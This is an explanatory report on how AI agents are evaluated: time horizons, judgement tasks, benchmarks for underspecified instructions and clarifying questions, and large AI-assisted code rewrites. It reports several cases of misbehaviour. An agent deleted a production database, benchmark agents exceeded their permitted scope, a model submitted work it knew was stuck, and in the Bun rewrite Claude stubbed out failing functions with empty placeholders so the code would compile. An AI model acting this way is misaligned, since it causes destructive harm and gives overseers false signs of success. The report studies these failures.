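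The low ratings may reflect missing context as well as poor judgement. METR's researchers know which evaluations they already have, which ideas they have tried and dropped, and what they have the resources to run. A model has this information only if someone provides it. Comparing the models with capable outsiders who receive the same instructions would help to separate the two explanations. METR's contractors provide a similar comparison for software tasks.

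METR also asked models to score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than humans. The dataset was probably Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. METR used the dataset to evaluate Claude Mythos 5.1 at the start of September and Opus 5.5 three weeks later.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes LMCA as a collection of 560 positions on subjects such as philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, with 1,461 arguments against them. Experts often disagree about which position is right, but they can judge whether an objection is good. For example, if the position is that lying is always wrong, one critic might object that a lie can save a life. Another might point out that the text misquotes Kant, which may be true, but correcting the quotation would not weaken the position.

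*Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available* describes an early version of the dataset, which had separate ratings for each objection's strength, centrality, correctness, clarity and overall quality, and for whether it contained dead weight or kept to a single issue. A model's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts'. The score is 1 if the two sets of ratings rise and fall exactly in line, and about 0 if they are unrelated. A model that is consistently harsher than the experts can still score 1, because the overall level of its ratings doesn't affect the correlation.

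The experts gave 2,140 ratings in all, so more than half of the arguments have only one. In the early version, a single researcher, Emery Cooper, rated the vast majority, and three colleagues each rated more than a hundred of the same items as a check. The team put great effort into the ratings, and having one main rater makes them more consistent. But a model may score low partly because it disagrees with Cooper, as a good philosopher from a different tradition might. METR's result is solid evidence that models do not yet rate arguments the way these experts do, but weaker evidence that models are bad at philosophy.

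These tasks produce no measure comparable to a time horizon, which requires a clear line between success and failure. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who was about to join the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models did worse on open-ended work. He said that a fuller understanding would take much more research.

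### Why automatic grading could produce the gap

Reinforcement learning needs a grade for each practice attempt. In programming, a developer can write a set of tests once, and a computer can then use them to grade a million attempts for little money. The training process adjusts the model's weights so that the choices in successful attempts become more likely. Over many rounds, the model can learn to look for its own errors, recover from a failed command and keep working until the tests pass.

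Designing evaluations is much harder to practise this way. A researcher would have to read every proposal, which is slow and expensive, and two researchers might well grade the same proposal differently. A company could train another model to imitate the researchers' grades, but the agent might then learn to write proposals that get higher grades from the grading model without being better.

METR chose problems for its original suite that a computer could score, and the training tasks share this feature. Time horizons could therefore grow quickly even if judgement improved much more slowly. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* offers some support for this. It found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. It found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark on which models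 work without external tools. Epoch suggested that developers had not focused their training on that kind of setup, but it also had too little earlier data to be confident of detecting a change.

WeirdML's results can also be checked automatically. If progress on it really is slower, the important difference may be whether developers train models to do a task, rather than whether a computer can grade it. Automatic grading would then matter mainly because it makes training easier.

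More reinforcement learning has also not produced the sudden leap that some people expected. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had thought it plausible that a large increase in this training would bring METR's 50% horizon to eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours, though the doubling time had shortened from about 185 days in 2024 to about 135. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, which appeared after Time Horizon 1.1, argued that the faster pace would end in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning would make up such a sizable share of spending on computing that developers could no longer increase it much faster than their whole budget. The November doubling time of 3.6 months does not yet show a clear slowdown.

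The explanation would be hard to defend if judgement improved as fast as programming without training aimed at it. METR's results contain two hints of this. Models improved at similar rates on messier and cleaner software tasks, and the evaluations they designed went from clearly below the bar to borderline above it in a year. Neither hint is strong, because computers could score the messy tasks and developers may have trained their models on expert ratings of open-ended work.

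The explanation would also be weaker if developers gave models a great deal of practice with reliable expert grades and the models' judgement still lagged. The cause might then be missing context or some limit in how the models learn. Early evidence suggests that training does help models judge arguments. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that simple fine-tuning, a short extra round of training, can bring out a model's ability to evaluate conceptual reasoning. If so, models already have more of this ability than they normally show. But judging someone else's argument is easier than deciding which question to study, so this result may not extend to designing evaluations.

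Training on automatically graded tasks is a good explanation of the pattern, but METR's comparison cannot show that it is the cause. The judgement tasks also require more background knowledge, and their grading depends on the opinions of a few raters. Either could lower the models' scores.

### Disputes about the numbers

Time horizons matter most for the longest tasks, but those tasks also have the least data. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. METR acknowledged this and, in its notice about measurements above 16 hours, told readers not to rely on the highest figures. Cotra added that the number for Opus 4.6 should not be taken literally. But METR's estimates could be too low as well as too high. In the same essay, Cotra noted that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight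 hours at least some of the time. Agents had also made real progress on well-specified projects that would take a person weeks or months, such as writing a web browser, which a naive reading of their time horizons would not have predicted.

Even the measured times are rough. In the 2025 study, only 286 of 558 human attempts at the longer tasks succeeded, and METR ignored how long the failed attempts took. This makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who would have needed the most time are the most likely to give up. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that accounting for failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. If the workers METR timed were faster or slower than typical workers by about as much as people usually differ from each other, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3.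 Opus 4.5's five-hour horizon could then be anywhere from a little over two hours to about twelve.

The doubling time is much more robust, changing by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. An error that makes every task look half as long as it really is also halves every model's horizon, which leaves the growth rate unchanged. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave harder tasks to stronger workers, which would affect the growth rate by making those tasks look too short compared with the easy ones. METR thinks its times are probably longer than professionals would need in their ordinary work, because its contractors start with so little context.

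METR's method also relies on a disputed assumption, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and used the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty rises with length. He found that it barely rises between two and thirty minutes, so going from a three-minute horizon to a thirty-minute one is much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes is near the start of this flat stretch and o3's two hours is beyond its end, so METR's chart makes the progress between them look more impressive than it was. The later growth from hours to days is outside the flat stretch, where Fithian found that the relationship was close to METR's assumption.

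METR had found in 2025 that an exponential trend fitted the growth in horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and that reasonable changes to the fitting procedure made little difference to the trend. These results support the claim of rapid growth, but do not address Fithian's point that equal multiples on the time scale may not be equal steps in ability.

The most serious objection is that the tasks are too clean. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the more easily verified tasks in METR's original suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared data from inside OpenAI and Google with projections based on METR's results. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

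Those ratios exaggerate what is wrong with METR's measurements. Naam compared the companies' figures with estimates converted from a separate index of AI ability, not with horizons METR had measured for the same models. Some real assignments are also impossible for anyone to complete, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of assignments are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon will look very short however capable it is. Still, only a very large error could fully explain a gap of more than thirty times, and METR does not claim that its horizons apply directly to real jobs.

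METR says that an eight-hour time horizon does not mean an AI can do a professional's day of work. In follow-up research, METR found that agents performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. Time horizons are a good measure of how fast agents are improving at self-contained software tasks with complete instructions, but they don't reliably predict how agents will handle a one-sentence request from a manager.

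## Experiments that remove information from the instructions

METR's messiness analysis compared tasks that differed in many ways at once. A more direct way to measure how much missing information hurts performance is to give agents two versions of the same task, one with complete instructions and one with something left out. Several groups ran experiments like this in 2026.

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI made 285 reduced tasks from three existing benchmarks. MCP-Atlas tests whether agents can use outside software services, TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software company, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real code. The researchers chose tasks that models already did reasonably well on, so that a failure on the reduced version would not simply mean the task was too hard.

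### Deleting part of a task

A language model first reads the complete instructions and marks each removable piece. It sorts the pieces into four dimensions: goal (what to produce), constraint (rules and limits), input (where the data are) and context (background such as jargon or business rules). In the customer report, "a ten-page PDF" would be part of the goal, "only the past two years" a constraint, "the sales database" an input, and "a chain of shops counts as one customer" context.

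The model also gives each piece two scores, each of which can be 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality measures how badly the task would go if the agent used the wrong value, and guessability measures how easily the agent could work out the right one. The priority for removal is criticality × (1 − guessability). The required name of an output file scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, because nobody could guess it. The name of an input file scores 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, because the agent might find the file by looking through the folder.

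The model then deletes one or two pieces and tidies the wording. This is what it did to a payroll task from TheAgentCompany:

| | Original task | Reduced task |
|---|---|---|
| Folder | HR attendance folder | HR attendance folder |
| Files to use | April attendance data and salary rates | April attendance data and salary rates |
| What to do with them | Calculate each employee's total earnings | (deleted) |
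| File to create | April payroll, with columns "Name" and "Total Earnings" | April payroll, with columns "Name" and "Total Earnings" |

A good agent is supposed to ask what calculation to perform, but the column heading "Total Earnings" is still there, and many office workers would guess the calculation from it.

Pu and colleagues had agents attempt each reduced task several times to find out which deletions matter. They classed a task as outcome-critical if every attempt failed, divergent if some attempts succeeded but the results varied, and benign if the agents reliably succeeded. They excluded cases where the deletion had produced a different but complete task. For example, if "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users", an agent that lists everyone has done what it was told. Of 233 candidates from TheAgentCompany, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 were divergent and 15 were benign.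 The other 18 were excluded as new tasks.

In a further round, agents could ask questions of a simulated user, a language model that had both versions of the task. If an agent asked about the deleted detail, the simulated user supplied it. Otherwise, it left the matter to the agent's judgement. The agents' instructions warned them that critical information might be missing.

### How much agents recovered by asking

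The table shows how often agents succeeded in at least one of three attempts, averaged over the models tested. These were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, except that Opus 4.5 was not tested on SWE-Bench Pro.

| Benchmark | Complete instructions | Reduced | Reduced, with questions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| TheAgentCompany | 66% | 30% | 37% |
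| SWE-Bench Pro | 91% | 73% | 79% |

The size of the drop depends heavily on which reduced tasks the researchers kept. They made half of the MCP-Atlas set outcome-critical, but less than a third of the SWE-Bench Pro set. The drop is therefore a poor measure of how much harm a typical omission does.

Being able to ask questions helped Opus 4.5, but often not enough for it to complete the task. On the outcome-critical tasks from MCP-Atlas, it succeeded 14% of the time when it could not ask questions and 70% when it could. On those from TheAgentCompany, its success rate rose only from 7% to 20%, although it reached 54% with complete instructions.

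Models also differed widely in how often they asked questions. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of attempts and gained 32 percentage points, only one more than Opus 4.5, which asked in 73%. On SWE-Bench Pro, however, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts and gained 22 points, while Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and gained none. Gemini 3 Flash never asked any questions.

A language model graded the questions and found problems with their quality in 97% of the attempts where GPT-5.2 asked any. The most common problem across the models was bundling several questions together. Whether this is a fault is debatable, since a busy manager may well prefer one message with three questions to three messages. GPT-5.2 also asked for more than it needed in 38% of attempts, which is harder to excuse.

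### Early and late answers

An answer can also come too late. An agent might build a table for a quarterly report and only then learn that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such delays on 84 of the LHAW tasks. They inserted the missing information at a fixed point instead of letting the agents ask for it, and set that point relative to the number of steps the same model needed with complete instructions.

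They tested GPT-5.2, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They also tested DeepSeek V3.2, but only on MCP-Atlas. The table gives the success rates, again counting a task as a success if the model completed it in at least one of three attempts.

| Missing information | Given at the start | After 10% | After 50% | After 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas: goal | 80% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 40% |
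| MCP-Atlas: input | 57% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 33% |
| MCP-Atlas: constraint | 12% | 17% | 13% | 13% | 12% |
| SWE-Bench Pro: goal | 83% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Pro: input | 83% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| SWE-Bench Pro: constraint | 81% | 81% | 74% | 68% | 56% |

On MCP-Atlas, agents that learned the goal after 10% of the work did almost as well as agents that knew it from the start. When agents learned it after 30% of the work, success fell to 50%. Information about inputs lost its value more gradually, probably because an agent can find some of the data itself, whereas the goal affects nearly every step. The constraint tasks on MCP-Atlas can't be used to measure the effect of timing, because agents did no better on them with complete instructions.

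The study's abstract goes further, saying that an answer after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than no answer. That is wrong for SWE-Bench Pro, where even an answer after 90% of the work helped. Some of those repairs took only one step, so "early" and "late" were the same moment. Each figure in the table is based on only 18 to 31 combinations of model and task, so differences of a few points mean little. There was even less data on missing context.

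Gulati and colleagues also let three of the models decide when to ask questions, in 100 sessions each on tasks from TheAgentCompany. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. If the MCP-Atlas results also apply to these tasks, both models asked too late for questions about the goal.

### Gaps that appear during the work

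Some gaps only become visible once the work starts, as when an analyst opens the sales database and finds three columns that could mean "customer". *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) presents 300 tasks built around gaps like this, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. People put three to five "blockers" into each task. A blocker is a piece of missing, ambiguous or contradictory information that the agent needs but cannot guess or look up. For example, one query asks about "quick pit stops" in motor racing, but nothing defines how quick a stop has to be.

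Claude Opus 4.6's questions covered 11% of the blockers in a database task when it had only the task description, and 61% when it could also explore the database.

A language model plays the human colleague and answers only questions that address a blocker. The benchmark then scores the agent's questions on two things. Precision is the share of questions that address a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers that the agent resolves by asking. The combined score is:

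Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five blockers. If an agent asks 50 questions and four of them each resolve a different blocker, its precision is 8% and its recall is 80%, for a score of 14.5%. An agent that asks only one question, which resolves one blocker, has a precision of 100% but a recall of 20%, and scores 33%. An agent that asks five questions, four of which each resolve a different blocker, scores 80%.

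With complete information, the four models tested solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to ask for missing information, they solved 5% to 39%. On the software engineering tasks, success fell from 67–85% to 1–9%. An agent must resolve every blocker to pass, so its success rate falls much further than its rate of resolving individual blockers. If Opus 4.6 has a 61% chance of resolving each of four blockers, it will resolve all four in about 14% of attempts (0.61⁴), and at least once in three attempts about 36% of the time. Its actual result on the database tasks was 39%.

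GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 rarely noticed that anything was missing. Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

Newer models are much better at this. In early December, Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, listed Meta's Muse Wonder at 80%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77%, GPT-6 Astra at 65% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 59%. These appear to be success rates over three attempts. The leaderboard lists Opus 4.6 at 38%, but older text on the same page gives it 24%, so the new scores may not be comparable with the original ones. Even so, the top score on the leaderboard is about twice that of Opus 4.6.

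Training may explain much of the improvement. Trinh and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a blocker, a penalty of 0.1 for each unnecessary question, and a final reward for the share of blockers found. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database queries also helped with software engineering, and vice versa, which suggests the model learned something general about when to ask. But two-thirds of the benchmark's tasks are public, so developers could also have trained on them directly.

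Other researchers have had similar success on shorter problems. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that models merely told to ask for clarification either did so every time or asked vague questions, and that training worked better. With the method in *CLEAT* (2026), a model asked for clarification on 86% of vague instructions and was right about whether to ask 84% of the time.

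Results also depend on the scaffold. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) ran the HiL-Bench tasks in commercial programming agents. With default settings, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 7% and Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.7 solved 3%. Stronger instructions to ask questions and a special tool for asking them raised these figures to 53% and 15%. Some of the products discouraged questions once the agent had started writing code. Agents on the leaderboard are told from the start that a colleague is available, so a customer who uses a product with its default settings may see worse results than the leaderboard shows.

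### Acting on the wrong thing

Guessing is more dangerous when the agent can delete things. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which an agent working on a test system reportedly deleted the production database of a company called PocketOS, along with its backups. The paper's benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 families of operations tasks, such as deleting old code branches, restarting a service or silencing an alert.

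Each family has 32 versions of the same request. The wording varies across four levels of clarity about the intended action and four about the target, which may be given by an exact name or by a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several objects. In some versions a mistake would stay contained, and in others it would affect a shared system. The correct action is the same in every version, and a program checks what the agent altered.

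Agents made the most errors when the request was vague about its target. In runs where they acted, they changed a wrong object 10% of the time when the request named the target exactly and 75% of the time when the target was vaguest. Vagueness about the intended action raised the rate from 32% to 50%. The amount of damage possible made almost no difference to whether agents acted. They did so in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64% of runs on shared ones.

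How often agents asked instead depended on the model and the scaffold. DeepSeek V4 asked in less than 2% of all runs and changed a wrong object in 32%. Claude Haiku 4.5, running in Claude Code, asked in 45% and changed a wrong object in 13%. The small model Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in OpenAI's scaffold as in another.

Ji and colleagues found that agents overstepped in 56% to 68% of the runs in which they acted, or 27% to 46% of all runs. Vague targets don't explain all of these errors, since agents went beyond the permitted scope in 31% of the runs where they acted on an exactly named target. The tests also used small or cheap models and switched off the confirmation prompts that many companies rely on, so they don't show how Fable 5.2 would behave.

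### When a question is worth asking

A simple calculation shows when an agent should ask. Let *p* be the chance that its guess is wrong, *L* the cost of a wrong guess and *c* the cost of a question. If asking always produces the right answer, the agent should ask whenever *pL* is greater than *c*. In these invented examples, a question takes up six minutes of the manager's time:

| Missing detail | Chance of a wrong guess | Cost of a wrong guess | Expected cost of guessing |
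|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a customer | 20% | 5 hours | 1 hour |
| How to sort a list | 50% | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| Which database to delete | 1% | 1,000 hours | 10 hours |

The agent should ask about the customers and the database but sort the list without asking, even though it is most likely to guess wrong about the sorting. For the customer report, a question takes 6 minutes and a wrong guess wastes five hours (300 minutes), so asking is worthwhile if the chance of a wrong guess is above 2%. If only half of the agent's questions get a useful answer, the threshold doubles to 4%. A question is also less valuable if the agent waits to ask it, because some of the five hours will already be lost.

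Pu and colleagues tested whether Sonnet 4.5 would ask fewer questions when answering them was more of a burden on the user. When told that the user was sitting beside it and that it should not guess, it asked 266 questions in 300 attempts. When told that the user was a busy executive, it asked 124. The 142 additional questions raised its average score for partial progress by 8.9 percentage points. Over 300 attempts, that is roughly equivalent to completing 27 more tasks, or one for about every five extra questions. At six minutes per question, asking would be worthwhile if a failed task wasted more than half an hour of the user's time.

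So at least one model asked fewer questions when asking had a greater downside. The agents in UnderSpecBench, which were different models, hardly responded to how serious a mistake would be. Agents also have difficulty estimating *p*. An agent that never notices that "customer" has two meanings effectively treats *p* as zero, so it will not ask even when asking has little downside and a mistake would be serious.

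### Deleted text and real requests

Deleting text is a convenient way to make a task underspecified, but it can produce instructions that no manager would write. One task in LHAW tells the agent to "make sure all cell values are in their cells" because LHAW deleted the words "horizontally centered". Real requesters usually leave out what seems obvious to them, whereas LHAW targets details that are both critical and hard to guess, so it probably exaggerates the harm done by an ordinary omission.

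Asking the simulated user for missing information is easier than asking a real one. The simulated user has exactly the information that is missing, it is always available, and its requirements never change. The agents are also warned that something may be missing, which real requests rarely mention.

Replacing a detail with vague wording is closer to how people write than deleting it, but the evidence conflicts on which makes tasks harder for agents. In a test by Pu and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash had a success rate of 19% with vague wording and 30% with deletion. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that deletion was harder for five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They made six reduced versions of each of 48 tasks and ran them in four scaffolds. With complete instructions, agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs.

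| What was unclear | Vague | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 25% | 12.5% |
| Context | 28% | 19% |
| Constraints | 34% | 0% |

Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, so an agent that stopped to ask usually failed. Huang and colleagues estimated that if each agent that asked had received complete instructions, success would have risen to 32% with a vague goal and 37% with a missing one. In the actual results, success was higher with a vague goal. Agents may notice that a goal is missing more easily than they notice that a vague goal has several meanings.

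Agents scored 0% when constraints were missing, even though they finished the work in 78% of these runs. Every time, they broke a rule that nobody had told them about, such as a ban on opening certain files. A new employee might have done the same. But real organisations have unwritten rules, and the agents seldom asked about them.

All of these experiments need a correct answer that the researchers can withhold and then supply. HiL-Bench, for instance, rejects any blocker without a single clear resolution, which excludes requests from people who don't yet know what they want.

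In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026), a professor of entrepreneurship, describes asking the model to recreate a famously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught at the University of Michigan in 1941. The new version was supposed to be fun and to teach people about poetry. Fable 5.2 researched all 35 major works on Auden's list, wrote the material and built a website, which Mollick thought would have taken people months. He found no major errors.

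The first version was a fifteen-week course with tests, which Mollick called "a brutal slog through the most boring webpages". He told the model to make something beautiful, and it produced a children's game in which the player rang bells. Later, when he asked it to explain why a poem's rhythm or choice of words mattered, it wrote confident interpretations that did not take into account what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but had not found any of them on its own. Mollick wondered whether the cause was a difference in taste, his own failure to specify what he wanted, or a weakness in the AI.

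Whether the model or the request was at fault seems to depend on the mistake. Mollick had asked for fun, so the model was at fault for the dull first version. The request was partly to blame for the bells, because Mollick asked for a "beautiful" site without saying whether it was for adults or children, though a good designer would probably have guessed. Leaving out Auden's views looks like poor judgement, since they were an obvious source for a site about Auden's course.

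A question at the start might have prevented the children's game, but Mollick may not have been able to describe the site he wanted until he had seen a few he disliked. In such cases a quick draft can be more useful than a question. This works well when a new version takes minutes and the requester can tell at a glance that the old one is dull. It works less well for a report, where a wrong definition of "customer" on page three is much easier to miss.

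## Software work with and without a full specification

When engineers move a working program to a different programming language, the old version serves as an almost complete specification for the new one. Mollick had no such specification for the poetry website. Most changes to existing software also lack one, because a repair or a new feature has to satisfy the maintainers, the people responsible for a project's code, and many of their standards are unwritten. Comparing the two kinds of work helps to separate the effect of a task's length from the effect of its vagueness.

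### Moving Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun is a program for running JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. It was originally written in Zig, which requires programmers to specify when to release each piece of memory. When someone forgot, Bun leaked memory or crashed. Rust releases memory automatically, and its compiler (the software that turns code into a runnable program) rejects many of these mistakes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), describes using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to move all 535,496 lines to Rust in 11 days in May.

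Engineers used to regard rewriting software from scratch as foolish. The software writer Joel Spolsky called it the worst strategic mistake a software company could make (Engineer's Codex, 2026, *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*). According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a rewrite that a team expects to finish in nine months can take more than two years, because colleagues keep adding features to the old version that the new one must then include. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew Bun's code thoroughly would have needed about a year to rewrite it. The AI cost around $165,000 at list prices.

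Bun had an unusually good specification. Its tests make more than a million checks, and they are written in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so Sumner could run them unchanged on the Rust version. For behavior the tests didn't cover, an agent could read the Zig code.

Sumner still had two large decisions to make before the work began, and chose to convert everything at once and to keep the new code as close as possible to the old, leaving improvements for later. Sumner then spent about three hours working out with Claude how each common pattern in Zig should look in Rust, and Claude wrote up the result as a guide. They tried the guide on three of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest.

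Up to 64 copies of Claude ran at once. One copy wrote a piece of code, two others looked for errors in it, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers saw only the code, not the writer's reasoning, because Sumner had found that the copy that wrote the code was biased toward getting it accepted. Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the output and, when something went wrong, usually changed the instructions that had produced the bad code instead of fixing the code by hand.

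The project still had many problems. Two minutes into the main run, copies of Claude that shared a folder began to set aside or erase one another's unfinished work. Later, Sumner asked Claude to get all the parts of the program to compile, and Claude did so by replacing the functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. That instruction was underspecified, but the rest of the project was very well specified, which limited the damage because an empty function will usually fail its tests. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

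In two days the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23. Sumner adopted the Rust version after it passed every test on all six platforms Bun supports and he had checked by hand that the tests were really running. Even so, the rewrite is known to have broken 19 things that used to work. In one case, Claude had copied an instruction into a type of Rust check that is left out of the release version, along with everything inside it, so the feature worked on the developers' machines but broke for users. In another, Claude set a temporary storage limit and never replaced it, which reduced the number of file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to about 270,000, too few for some real projects.

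A million checks had missed these 19 faults, so even this specification was incomplete. The team fixed all of them, and the Rust version also fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig release. In a test that builds the same small project 2,000 times in a row, the old version of Bun ended up using 6.7 gigabytes of memory and the Rust version 0.6.

Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so this account comes from an employee describing the success of one of the company's own models. Willison (2026), an independent developer, looked inside a copy of Claude Code and found a version of Bun newer than any public release, which fits Sumner's statement that Claude Code had already switched. The estimate of a year's work for three people is harder to check.

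### GitHub's slower rewrite

The code-hosting company GitHub rewrote the software that runs its Copilot programming agent, moving it from TypeScript to Rust. In the company's own account, *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) writes that a project of this size "wasn't affordable before agents".

GitHub's finished program was about as big as the new Bun, but InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the developers replaced the old program in stages and kept releasing new versions throughout. They made the changes through 128 pull requests, proposed changes that colleagues can review before they become part of the main code. Both people and automated tests checked the work. If all the new code arrived this way, the average request contained more than 6,000 lines, which is a lot for anyone to read closely.

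| | Bun | GitHub Copilot's runtime |
|---|---|---|
| New version | About 780,000 lines | More than 800,000 lines |
| Time taken | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| Cost of AI | About $165,000 | $120,000, according to headlines |
| Approach | Everything at once | In stages, with releases continuing |

Jovanović (2026) points out in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that headlines credited the result to one engineer and $120,000 worth of AI. The human reviews suggest that other people also contributed. GitHub took nine times as long as Sumner but spent less on AI, if the headline figure is right. The staged approach and the human reviews probably account for much of the extra time, though GitHub may also have run fewer agents at once.

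### Rebuilding programs with nobody watching

Engineers steered both of these projects from start to finish. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, the agent works without an engineer. It is given a program it can run but whose code it cannot read, along with the documentation and some example tests. It has to write a new program that produces exactly the same output, including on tests it has not seen. The 25 programs range from small command-line utilities to cryptography and interpreters, which are programs that run other programs.

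The agent has no colleague to question, but it hardly needs one because it can test the original program. If the documentation doesn't explain what should happen when a file is empty, the agent can give the program an empty file and get an immediate answer that is always correct.

Under these conditions, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology program with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks. Gotree is only about 3% as long as the old Bun, so this result does not show that Sumner's supervision was unnecessary.

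When Epoch launched the full benchmark in June 2026, Opus 4.7 had the best score, 56%. Every model failed on the most complex programs, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. The 19-day run cost $2,600. Stronger models have come out since, but these results show that long, complex tasks can be hard even when the agent can look up every answer in a complete specification.

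Some of the models may have seen the original programs during training, since the programs are all open source. Epoch AI screened the programs for signs of memorisation. Agents rebuilt several programs with no such signs and failed on some that had them, so memorisation is unlikely to explain most of the successes, though Epoch could not rule out that it helped.

### Patches that pass the tests

In most established projects, a maintainer reads each proposed change even if it passes the tests, and may reject it because it is clumsy, ignores the project's conventions or will make later work harder. To find out how often this would happen to AI-written code, Parker Whitfill and three colleagues at METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three open-source projects to review 296 patches, or small code changes, by five AI models.

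The patches were attempts to fix real problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that counts a problem as solved if the patch passes a set of tests. About nine in ten had passed. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch, and they could accept it or ask for changes, as in their ordinary work.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before, and accepted only 68% of them. Maintainers evidently differ from one another, or change their minds, so a raw acceptance rate would make the AI models look worse than they are. The researchers therefore divided each model's rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%, meaning that its patches were accepted half as often as the human ones.

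After adjusting for the maintainers' inconsistency, the models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with automatic tests, which means the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

The maintainers' reasons varied in seriousness. Some patches worked but were wordy or broke with the project's usual style. Others damaged a different part of the program, and some did not properly fix the problem. Unwritten standards can explain the complaints about style, but not the failed fixes, which better tests might have caught. The study is therefore evidence about weak tests as well as about maintainers' unwritten standards.

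AI developers also seem able to improve their models' code quality. Better code quality accounted for most of the gain from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, while GPT-5 was much weaker at it than Anthropic's models of the time. The researchers found that scores from maintainers rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores. Among models that were the best available when released, the gap was only 4 points, with a standard error of 12, so that comparison gives no evidence that the two rates differ.

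The models were at a disadvantage because each had a single attempt, while a human contributor could have revised the patch after the first complaint. But the researchers also told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helped the models. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the problems and does not regard the gap as a basic limit on what agents can do. All five models date from 2025 or earlier.

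### Developers in their own projects

A patch has no effect on anyone's working day until someone has to check it. In early 2025, METR measured that effect directly with 16 experienced programmers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, had each of them list real jobs in a project they had worked on for five years on average. The programmers supplied 246 jobs, which took about two hours each. For nearly all of them, the computer equivalent of a coin toss decided whether the programmer could use AI. The researchers then compared the times:

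*S* = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1

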